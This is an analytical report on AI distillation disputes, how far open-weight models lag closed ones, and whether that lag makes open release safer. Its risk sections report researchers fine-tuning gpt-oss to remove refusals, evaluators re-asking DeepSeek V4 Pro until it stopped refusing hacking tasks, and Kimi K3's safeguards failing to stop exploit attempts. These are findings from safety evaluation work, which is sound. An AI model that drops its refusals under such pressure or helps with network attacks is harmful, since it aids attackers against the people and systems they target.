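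The numbers measure different things. The 16 million exchanges are about twenty times as many as the samples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, but Anthropic attributed them to three companies, and an exchange need not contain useful training data. OpenAI's 16,000 requests were attempts, and the company did not say how many succeeded. If most had, they would have produced about as many traces as NovaSky used to train Sky-T1, which shows that a competitor can benefit from a small amount of a developer's text. The requests averaged about four per user, so no single account would have stood out by volume.

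OpenAI said the July activity began on the 1st and that it had completely stopped it by the 28th. In its 30 September statement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or directly accessed stored conversations. It was unsure whether they were all working together.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to know whether Moonshot had copied from his company, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's September statement went further than Brockman had, although trying to extract reasoning is not the same as training a particular model on it.

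Nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would verify the October claims about GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK also points out that the allegations mainly concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has established them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation is an ordinary technique and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The dispute is about whether the accused companies had permission to distil the models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with those companies, but they also hold account records that outsiders can't see, so their claims deserve more weight than rumours but less than published evidence.

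### Whether Kimi K3 learned from closed models

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk published *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The paper compares the outputs of open models with hidden reasoning from closed ones, without relying on the accusers' records. Using 90 questions, the researchers gave open models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and looked at how the open models continued it.

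The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3's continuations of certain prompts were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, and a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

Similarity is weak evidence because it can arise in several ways. A model may have learned from web pages or public datasets that contain another model's text, without its developer knowing the source. Two developers may have trained on the same problems, which often have only a few sensible solutions. Reinforcement learning can also produce similar habits independently, as it did when R1-Zero began to write "wait" and check its work. And because anyone may train on gpt-oss's traces, a model trained on them could also resemble GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI's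 open and closed models reason alike.

How much the resemblance proves depends on how often it would occur without copying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all suspected models had learned from a closed model's hidden reasoning, and that 90% of those would show this kind of resemblance. If 10% of the other models would show it too, a model that resembles the closed one has a 90% chance of having learned from it:

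0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If 60% of the others would show it, the chance falls to 60%, barely more than before the test.

The test flagged neither Inkling nor the DeepSeek model, which suggests that this false-alarm rate isn't extremely high, but two models are too few to measure it. If the rate were 60%, the test would still flag neither of two models that had never learned from Claude 16% of the time. The DeepSeek model is also an awkward comparison, because Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude. Either that model did not learn much from Claude's reasoning, or the test can miss a model that did.

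Testing many more models with known training histories would give a better estimate. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) moves toward this by calibrating similarity scores against a pool of candidate models. The developer of a closed model could also hide a statistical pattern in its outputs and look for it in a suspected student model, but many existing patterns cause so many false alarms that the student's developer could deny copying.

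Records would be more convincing than any comparison of outputs. Server logs and account records could show that a company collected a closed model's reasoning, and its training data could show that it used the text. But neither would show how much the text improved the model. Measuring that would require training Kimi K3 again without the disputed data, which only Moonshot could do.

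## How far open models trail closed ones now

Open-weight models have overtaken o1, o3 and o4-mini on a broad index of ability, but the best closed models have also improved, and most estimates put open models between two and ten months behind them. We can measure how far Kimi K3 trails closed models from test scores and release dates alone, without knowing whether Moonshot trained it on their reasoning.

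### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to pick a score on a test, find the date when a closed model first reached it, and count the days until an open-weight model did. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched it on several tests, so the lag at those scores was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

The example comes from *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs one of the benchmarks it uses. Ihle and his co-authors repeated the calculation on 17 benchmarks, usually at every multiple of 5%, and found about 110 lags.

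Even choosing the date from which to measure the lag takes some judgement. R1 also beat the full o1 on AIME 2024. OpenAI published o1's score on the day it released o1-preview, but released o1 itself in December, in ChatGPT on the 5th and in the API on the 17th. R1 therefore trailed o1 on that exam by 130 days counting from the published score, 46 from the ChatGPT release and 34 from the API release.

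A lag of this kind measures how old a closed model's score was when an open model matched it. It leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, so a sudden leap by closed models won't show up in the estimate until an open model makes the same leap. People usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure in advance.

Epoch AI measures the lag as a daily average. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by one day every day until a stronger open model comes out, and the average includes the waits between releases. To decide what counts as clearly better, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates every model's rating. An open model has caught up if it comes out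 ahead in at least 5% of these samples, so a model that is probably worse can still pass.

### The o-series as a fixed target

Epoch AI's capability index is a broader test than a mathematics exam. The table pairs each o-series model with an open-weight model that outscored it on the index. Another open model may have done so earlier, so the lags are upper limits. The lag for o1 runs from its API release, the date Epoch AI uses.

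| o-series model | Index score | Open-weight model | Index score | Total parameters | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139 | 671 billion | 130 days |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 141.6 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 142.2 | 685 billion | 117 days |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | 235 billion | 220 days |
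| o4-mini (April 2025) | 146.9 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | 1 trillion | 286 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | 1 trillion | 286 days |

The scores for o1 and o1-mini come from a later edition of Epoch AI's index, in which o3's score is 0.2 points lower. That difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which is several points for each model. Kimi K2.5's one-point lead over o3 could easily be chance. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, about a year after o3, has a more convincing lead with a score of 151.6.

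On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, one point below o3-mini and six below o4-mini. OpenAI's own comparison is more favorable to gpt-oss-120b, but the index's estimate for the model is especially uncertain.

The gap can vary widely from test to test. Ihle's benchmark, WeirdML, measures how well models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not really catch up with the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, and that open models still trailed o1 after 11 months. By then, models distilled from R1 had long since matched o1 in competition mathematics.

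A much smaller model has also passed o1 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI labels as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scores 144.9, about two points below o4-mini and o3. It appeared in February 2026, 435 days after o1 reached the API. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming GPU, though the compressed model might score lower than the one Alibaba hosts.

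### The best closed models as a moving target

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag grows to six months if an open model has to score higher than the closed one outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate than the four-month one.

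Other general estimates are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the look-back method to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who has tracked the lag up to December 2026, found that most lags were between two and six months. The shortest recent lag was 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

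Mozilla derived its 4.4-month lag from the work of METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's data can also yield a longer lag. A reader commenting on Ihle's post pointed out that the Kimi K2 model of November 2025 managed tasks of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

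According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an open model four months behind the best closed model can handle tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long.

The lag in hacking ability is estimated separately, because governments worry about hacking most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open models from spring and early summer 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude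 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps. By October 2026, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, which trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Ihle and his co-authors found that it was shortest when R1 came out and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months, so a typical fluctuation could explain the difference. AISI's tests show a shorter lag in hacking. Dborin, the founder of the company Doubleword, forecast in *Prediction*, on the company's blog, that an open model would draw level with the best closed ones on 3 December 2026.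 Raschka gives a short lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Six lags for one model

Several organisations tested GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. One was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows which closed model each evaluator found comparable to GLM-5.2 and how much earlier that model came out.

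| Evaluator | What it measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | At most 2.0 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Hacking overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
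| AISI | A long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The developer's claim gives the shortest lag. The rest of the variation comes mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer example. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which chose its own benchmarks before seeing any results, estimated the lag at about eight months.

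CAISI treats each model as a student sitting an exam. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed 93% of the time.

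The overall score gives equal weight to five subjects, and the gap varies greatly between them. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about three points of GPT-5.5 on every test. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 46%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. Giving mathematics more weight would therefore shorten the measured lag. CAISI's benchmarks for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, which may be one reason it found a shorter lag for that model than for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

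### Public tests and private ones

Ihle and his co-authors found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The trend over time was much the same on both. Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, or adjust a model until it does well on one, which they can't easily do when the questions are secret. The researchers suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because closed developers have more customers to learn from and less need to impress people with benchmark scores.

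CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. PortBench is CAISI's own secret test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS mock AIME 2025 | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
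| PortBench | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Scores on the mathematics and science tests are too close to the maximum to show a large gap between open and closed models, while PortBench leaves plenty of room for one. An open model could trail on PortBench because the test is secret, because it is hard, or because rewriting a whole program takes many steps.

Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. Some evaluators keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a host with a faulty setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. This doesn't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some tests meant to be private. OpenAI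 had access to FrontierMath problems, and ARC's semi-private questions pass through the closed companies' interfaces.

At least one open model, Kimi K3, nearly matches two closed models on the overall index from Vals AI, which tests models on private sets of questions written by experts in fields such as law and finance. Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, against 75.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 74.8% for Claude Opus 5, according to Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited*. But the Vals AI results that Gradient discusses also include SWE-bench Verified, a public test with known faults, on which Kimi K3 scored 93.4%.

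The evidence supports adding a few months to any estimate made from public benchmarks, but it is too thin to show exactly how many, because few private tests cover both open and closed models over several years. Ihle and his co-authors also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which of their lags to accept when a benchmark lacked results for some important models, and they overruled it only to accept lags it had rejected.

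### Long tasks and withheld models

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it trailed only a few of the best closed models on most benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The closed models in Moonshot's comparison were between 7 and 49 days old, as scaling01 points out, so the lag was a matter of weeks if the benchmarks are taken at face value.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

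The gap was even wider on ExploitBench, the browser-exploitation test that OpenAI used in its transfer study. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. ExploitBench is public, so secret questions don't explain Kimi K3's low score. A model can apparently keep up on exams and everyday coding but fall well behind on other difficult work.

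It is less clear that length itself is the problem. AISI found that open models had a longer lag on its simulated attacks than on its short tasks, but it has few simulations and treats the comparison as weaker evidence. A model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may have lost track of its plan, or it may lack the skill for the next step.

Models that tie on an agentic test can also differ in speed. On AA-Briefcase, a test of longer tasks, Kimi K3 used 120,000 tokens and 83 turns per task and took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Part of the delay comes from Moonshot's slow servers.

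All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model is released or its developer publishes a score. Closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI names this as one reason its figure may be too low. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Kimi K2.5 overtook o3 on Epoch AI's index 286 days after the release, but 403 days after the announcement. Outsiders can correct for such delays only for models they know about.

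### What runs on one machine

The open models that trail closed ones by the least time are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for Kimi K2.6, 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot already compresses them. Just holding the model in memory would take twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

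Most users will therefore have to rent Kimi K3 from a hosting company, much as they would a closed model. Running it costs $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Moonshot has nearly tripled the size of its models since K2.6, which probably explains some of its progress against closed models. Larger models aren't always more capable, though. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, although DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters.

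In a chart that Mozilla published in September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 index points below the best model of any kind, and the best open model that fits on a single GPU scored about 23 points below. The gap between the two open models was therefore larger than the gap between the server model and the best closed model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU, then costing less than $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a passage preserved by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI added that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

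Qwen 3.5 Flash offers a rough check on whether this still held in 2026. Its score of 144.9 falls between those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index in March 2025, and o3, which passed 144.9 on 16 April. Qwen 3.5 Flash appeared 315 days after o3, so by the strict rule it was just over ten months behind, near the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored almost 12 points higher. This is one model on one index, and a better small model may have existed at the time, which would make the lag shorter.

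Scores for the newest small models are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 on its index and says it will be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, publishes the weights. The still smaller Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, scores 20. It is a looped transformer, which passes its text through the same layers several times, adding computation without adding parameters.

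These scores can't be compared with those from earlier in the year. In April, Kimi K2.6 led the open models with 54 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, GLM-5.2 scored only 51, although CAISI rates it the stronger model, probably because Artificial Analysis revises its index as tests become too easy. A lag calculated from scores on two versions of the index would be meaningless.

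Some users care less about the lag than about whether a model is good enough for a particular job. One programmer who commented on Ihle's post has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers Qwen3.6 27B, which is small enough to run on a single GPU. It does a lot of the boring work, and the programmer still understands the code at the end because the model needs close supervision.

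## Whether the gap makes open release safer

Because open models trail the best closed ones by several months, releasing them might seem fairly safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. When an open-weight model comes out, the best closed models are more capable.
2. A model that trails the best closed ones can't help anyone cause severe harm.
3. Releasing it therefore adds little risk.

The first premise has held for nearly every release so far. The second holds as long as even the best closed models are harmless, because anything weaker is then harmless too. Once closed models have become dangerous, an open model can trail them by months and still be dangerous, so the lag postpones the risk without removing it.

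OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving novices real help in creating a known biological threat. In hacking, roughly speaking, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical model can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

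OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both biology and hacking. By that standard, a small open model that only matches the o-series is also below High. The risk comes mainly from open models that later match the closed models of 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers of earlier open models had usually judged risk by how often the models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned one version of the model for biology and another for hacking, using the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its own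 reasoning models.

Most of the improvement in biology came from stopping the model's refusals and training it to use a web browser. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge and did worse on the other three. In the model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice test too. On another set of tests, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

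The comparison with human experts varied more. The table uses figures from the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | 20% | The fine-tuned model scored higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All the models scored higher |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert | All the models scored lower |
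| Explaining failures in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All the models scored lower |

The models were better than most experts at answering questions, but worse at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. That weakness matters because a novice in a laboratory will make many mistakes. gpt-oss also accepts only text, so a novice couldn't show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

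The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI, it scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges and hardly better than before the extra training. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early. This is not very reassuring about later models, because if general weaknesses were the main obstacle, ordinary progress would make open models better at hacking even if nobody trained them for it.

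OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers, but did not repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent.

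OpenAI declined the other three urgent ones:

- One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some hacking tests and expected little from repeating it everywhere. If it was wrong, the published scores are too low.
- Another was to stop requiring a model to do well at finding errors in published lab procedures before counting it as High in biology, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the requirement, saying that no other test gave the same signal. Since every model did badly on this test, requiring it makes High harder to reach.
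- The last concerned the comparison with closed models. A closed model that refuses a dangerous question gives an attacker nothing, so the reviewers wanted refusals to count as zero and to see how much an open model could add. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests.

The evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below the High threshold in August 2025 is fairly good, particularly for hacking, where the models failed completely on the harder tasks. For biology, the evidence depends more on OpenAI's choice of tests. Wallace and colleagues also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, though a determined attacker might try to.

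### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects very few people and deprives legitimate users of it. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could already be.

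The weakness of this argument is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success, and each new open model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. No single release looks important. After one release a month for two years, however, the chance is:

1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8%

Together, the developers would have made the attack nearly ten times as likely to succeed, even though each would have added only a little to the risk.

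The baseline changed even during OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through, two stronger Chinese models were released, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and they did about as well on biology tests as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished sooner, the same model would have seemed to add more risk.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. A sensible rule would use marginal risk to compare models below a fixed danger level and prohibit the release of anything above it. This works only if all the leading developers accept roughly the same limit. If a developer in another country ignored it, that developer's releases would eventually raise the baseline past the limit, and others could again argue that releasing similar models adds little risk.

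### Which safeguards survive release

Closed developers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. In 2026, Anthropic said it had banned the accounts of people who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery of this use partly to Anthropic running the models itself. The developer of an open model would probably not have found out about it.

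The protections inside an open model are weak. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals to near zero by training it further, while keeping its score on science questions about the same. Attackers often won't even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks.

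Filtering the pretraining data is more promising, because it keeps the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in their input, for example by a search tool.

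The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI removed hazardous material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, and the two did about equally well on biology, even though OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in this way. Using less biology data is a much milder measure than removing a topic entirely, so this result does not contradict the more encouraging evidence, but it suggests that light filtering achieves little.

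Filtering is also better suited to biological threats than to hacking. Biological threats require specific facts, which a developer can try to remove. Hacking draws on ordinary programming and on reasoning about how software behaves, and removing those would ruin the model for its legitimate users.

Distillation can also remove safeguards, because a student learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals. A base model trained on mathematics traces will learn to reason but not to refuse, however cautious the teacher was. Imitation models trained on ChatGPT's everyday conversations did pick up some of its caution, so a student can inherit caution, depending on which data its developer chooses. Filtering may survive distillation better, at least when the traces come from mathematics, because such traces contain few facts about biology. A student could still learn dangerous facts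 from its teacher if the traces mention them.

### When open models reach the thresholds

OpenAI first treated one of its models as having High hacking capability in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, they would reach High roughly between June and September 2026 and Critical between January and April 2027.

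| Level in hacking | First closed OpenAI model | Forecast for open models |
|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | June to September 2026 |
| Critical | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

The forecast depends on the lag staying the same, but AISI measured the lag before any open model had matched the large jumps in hacking ability of April 2026. It also depends on someone publishing the weights, and on OpenAI's announcements reliably indicating when the abilities first appeared. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so the model may have been somewhat below that level.

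The first forecast has held up fairly well. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on UK AISI's short hacking tasks but was weaker on long attacks. A month later, Kimi K3 did better on long attacks and completed one simulated attack in full. From that attack, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. This falls short of OpenAI's definition because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker.

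GLM-5.3 seems to have gone further. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers it the first open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict its release in April. Since Mythos was more capable than the closed models of February, an open model probably met OpenAI's criteria for High by the end of September. This is an inference from other tests, because nobody has published a test of GLM-5.3 against those criteria.

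It is too early to check the second forecast, but AISI has a suitable test in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberate weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received only a goal, and they invented techniques and built tools as they went. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

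AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in AISI's setup also gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, the test separates the Astra models from their predecessors, so an open model passing it would be strong evidence that the second forecast had come true. Help Net Security reports results only for OpenAI's models.

In two tests from November 2026, open models came much closer to closed ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes simulated break-ins by Vals AI, in which an open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model met 21 of the 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27.

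In the other test, by the security company A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any closed model tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on Zero Energy. An open model can therefore match GPT-5.6 Sol at finding planted flaws and still be far from Critical. A Security also left out Claude and the Astra models.

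The low price of open models can make up for some of the difference in ability. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed with probability:

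1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 76%

Repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and hundreds of failures on a real network would probably alert the network's owner. Repetition works best for attacks that someone can try out in private, such as searching published code for flaws.

### Whether anyone uses the time

A lag reduces risk only if defenders fix flaws before open models catch up. Some evidence suggests they do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies in April. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per company each month. The advantage was only about 40% compared with 26 large companies from outside China, and finding a flaw doesn't ensure that every user installs the fix. Anthropic also chose the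 13 companies, so they may have been improving anyway.

A few months may be enough time for a large software company to prepare, but not for a hospital with old computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, concludes more gloomily from AISI's figures that the gap between the models companies can control and the models anyone can have is shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI also says that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

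So far, open models have not caused an obvious catastrophe. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. A few weeks later, companies disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software during what people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it.

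Neither the quiet weeks nor the surge in disclosed flaws settles the question. Attackers may take months to build a new model into their operations, and victims often discover a break-in long afterwards. Successful defence would also produce a surge in disclosed flaws, and closed models may have found many of them. Lambert describes an exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have had to attract victims to the page, and the discovery could equally have led to a fix.

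### How much models help in biology

The dates for biology are different. OpenAI treated a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. If open models trail in biology by the same 4 to 7 months as in hacking, they would have caught up with ChatGPT agent between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a big assumption. AISI's tests of open models cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities.

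Test scores have risen. In 2025, poor laboratory troubleshooting was one of the main reasons gpt-oss stayed below High, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. It is harder to tell whether a model that scores well would actually help someone working in a laboratory.

One randomized trial tested this directly on 153 novices, some of whom had help from mid-2025 AI models. On the main measure, those with AI did not do significantly better than those without it. This is better evidence than a written exam because the participants had to do the work, and it suggests that the practical danger is smaller than high exam scores imply.

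But a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. If AI doubled a novice's chance of completing a difficult procedure from 5% to 10%, a trial with 153 participants in two equal groups would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The models are also more than a year old, and people with more expertise might misuse them too. A trained biologist may need help with just one step, and could recognise a wrong answer that would mislead a beginner.

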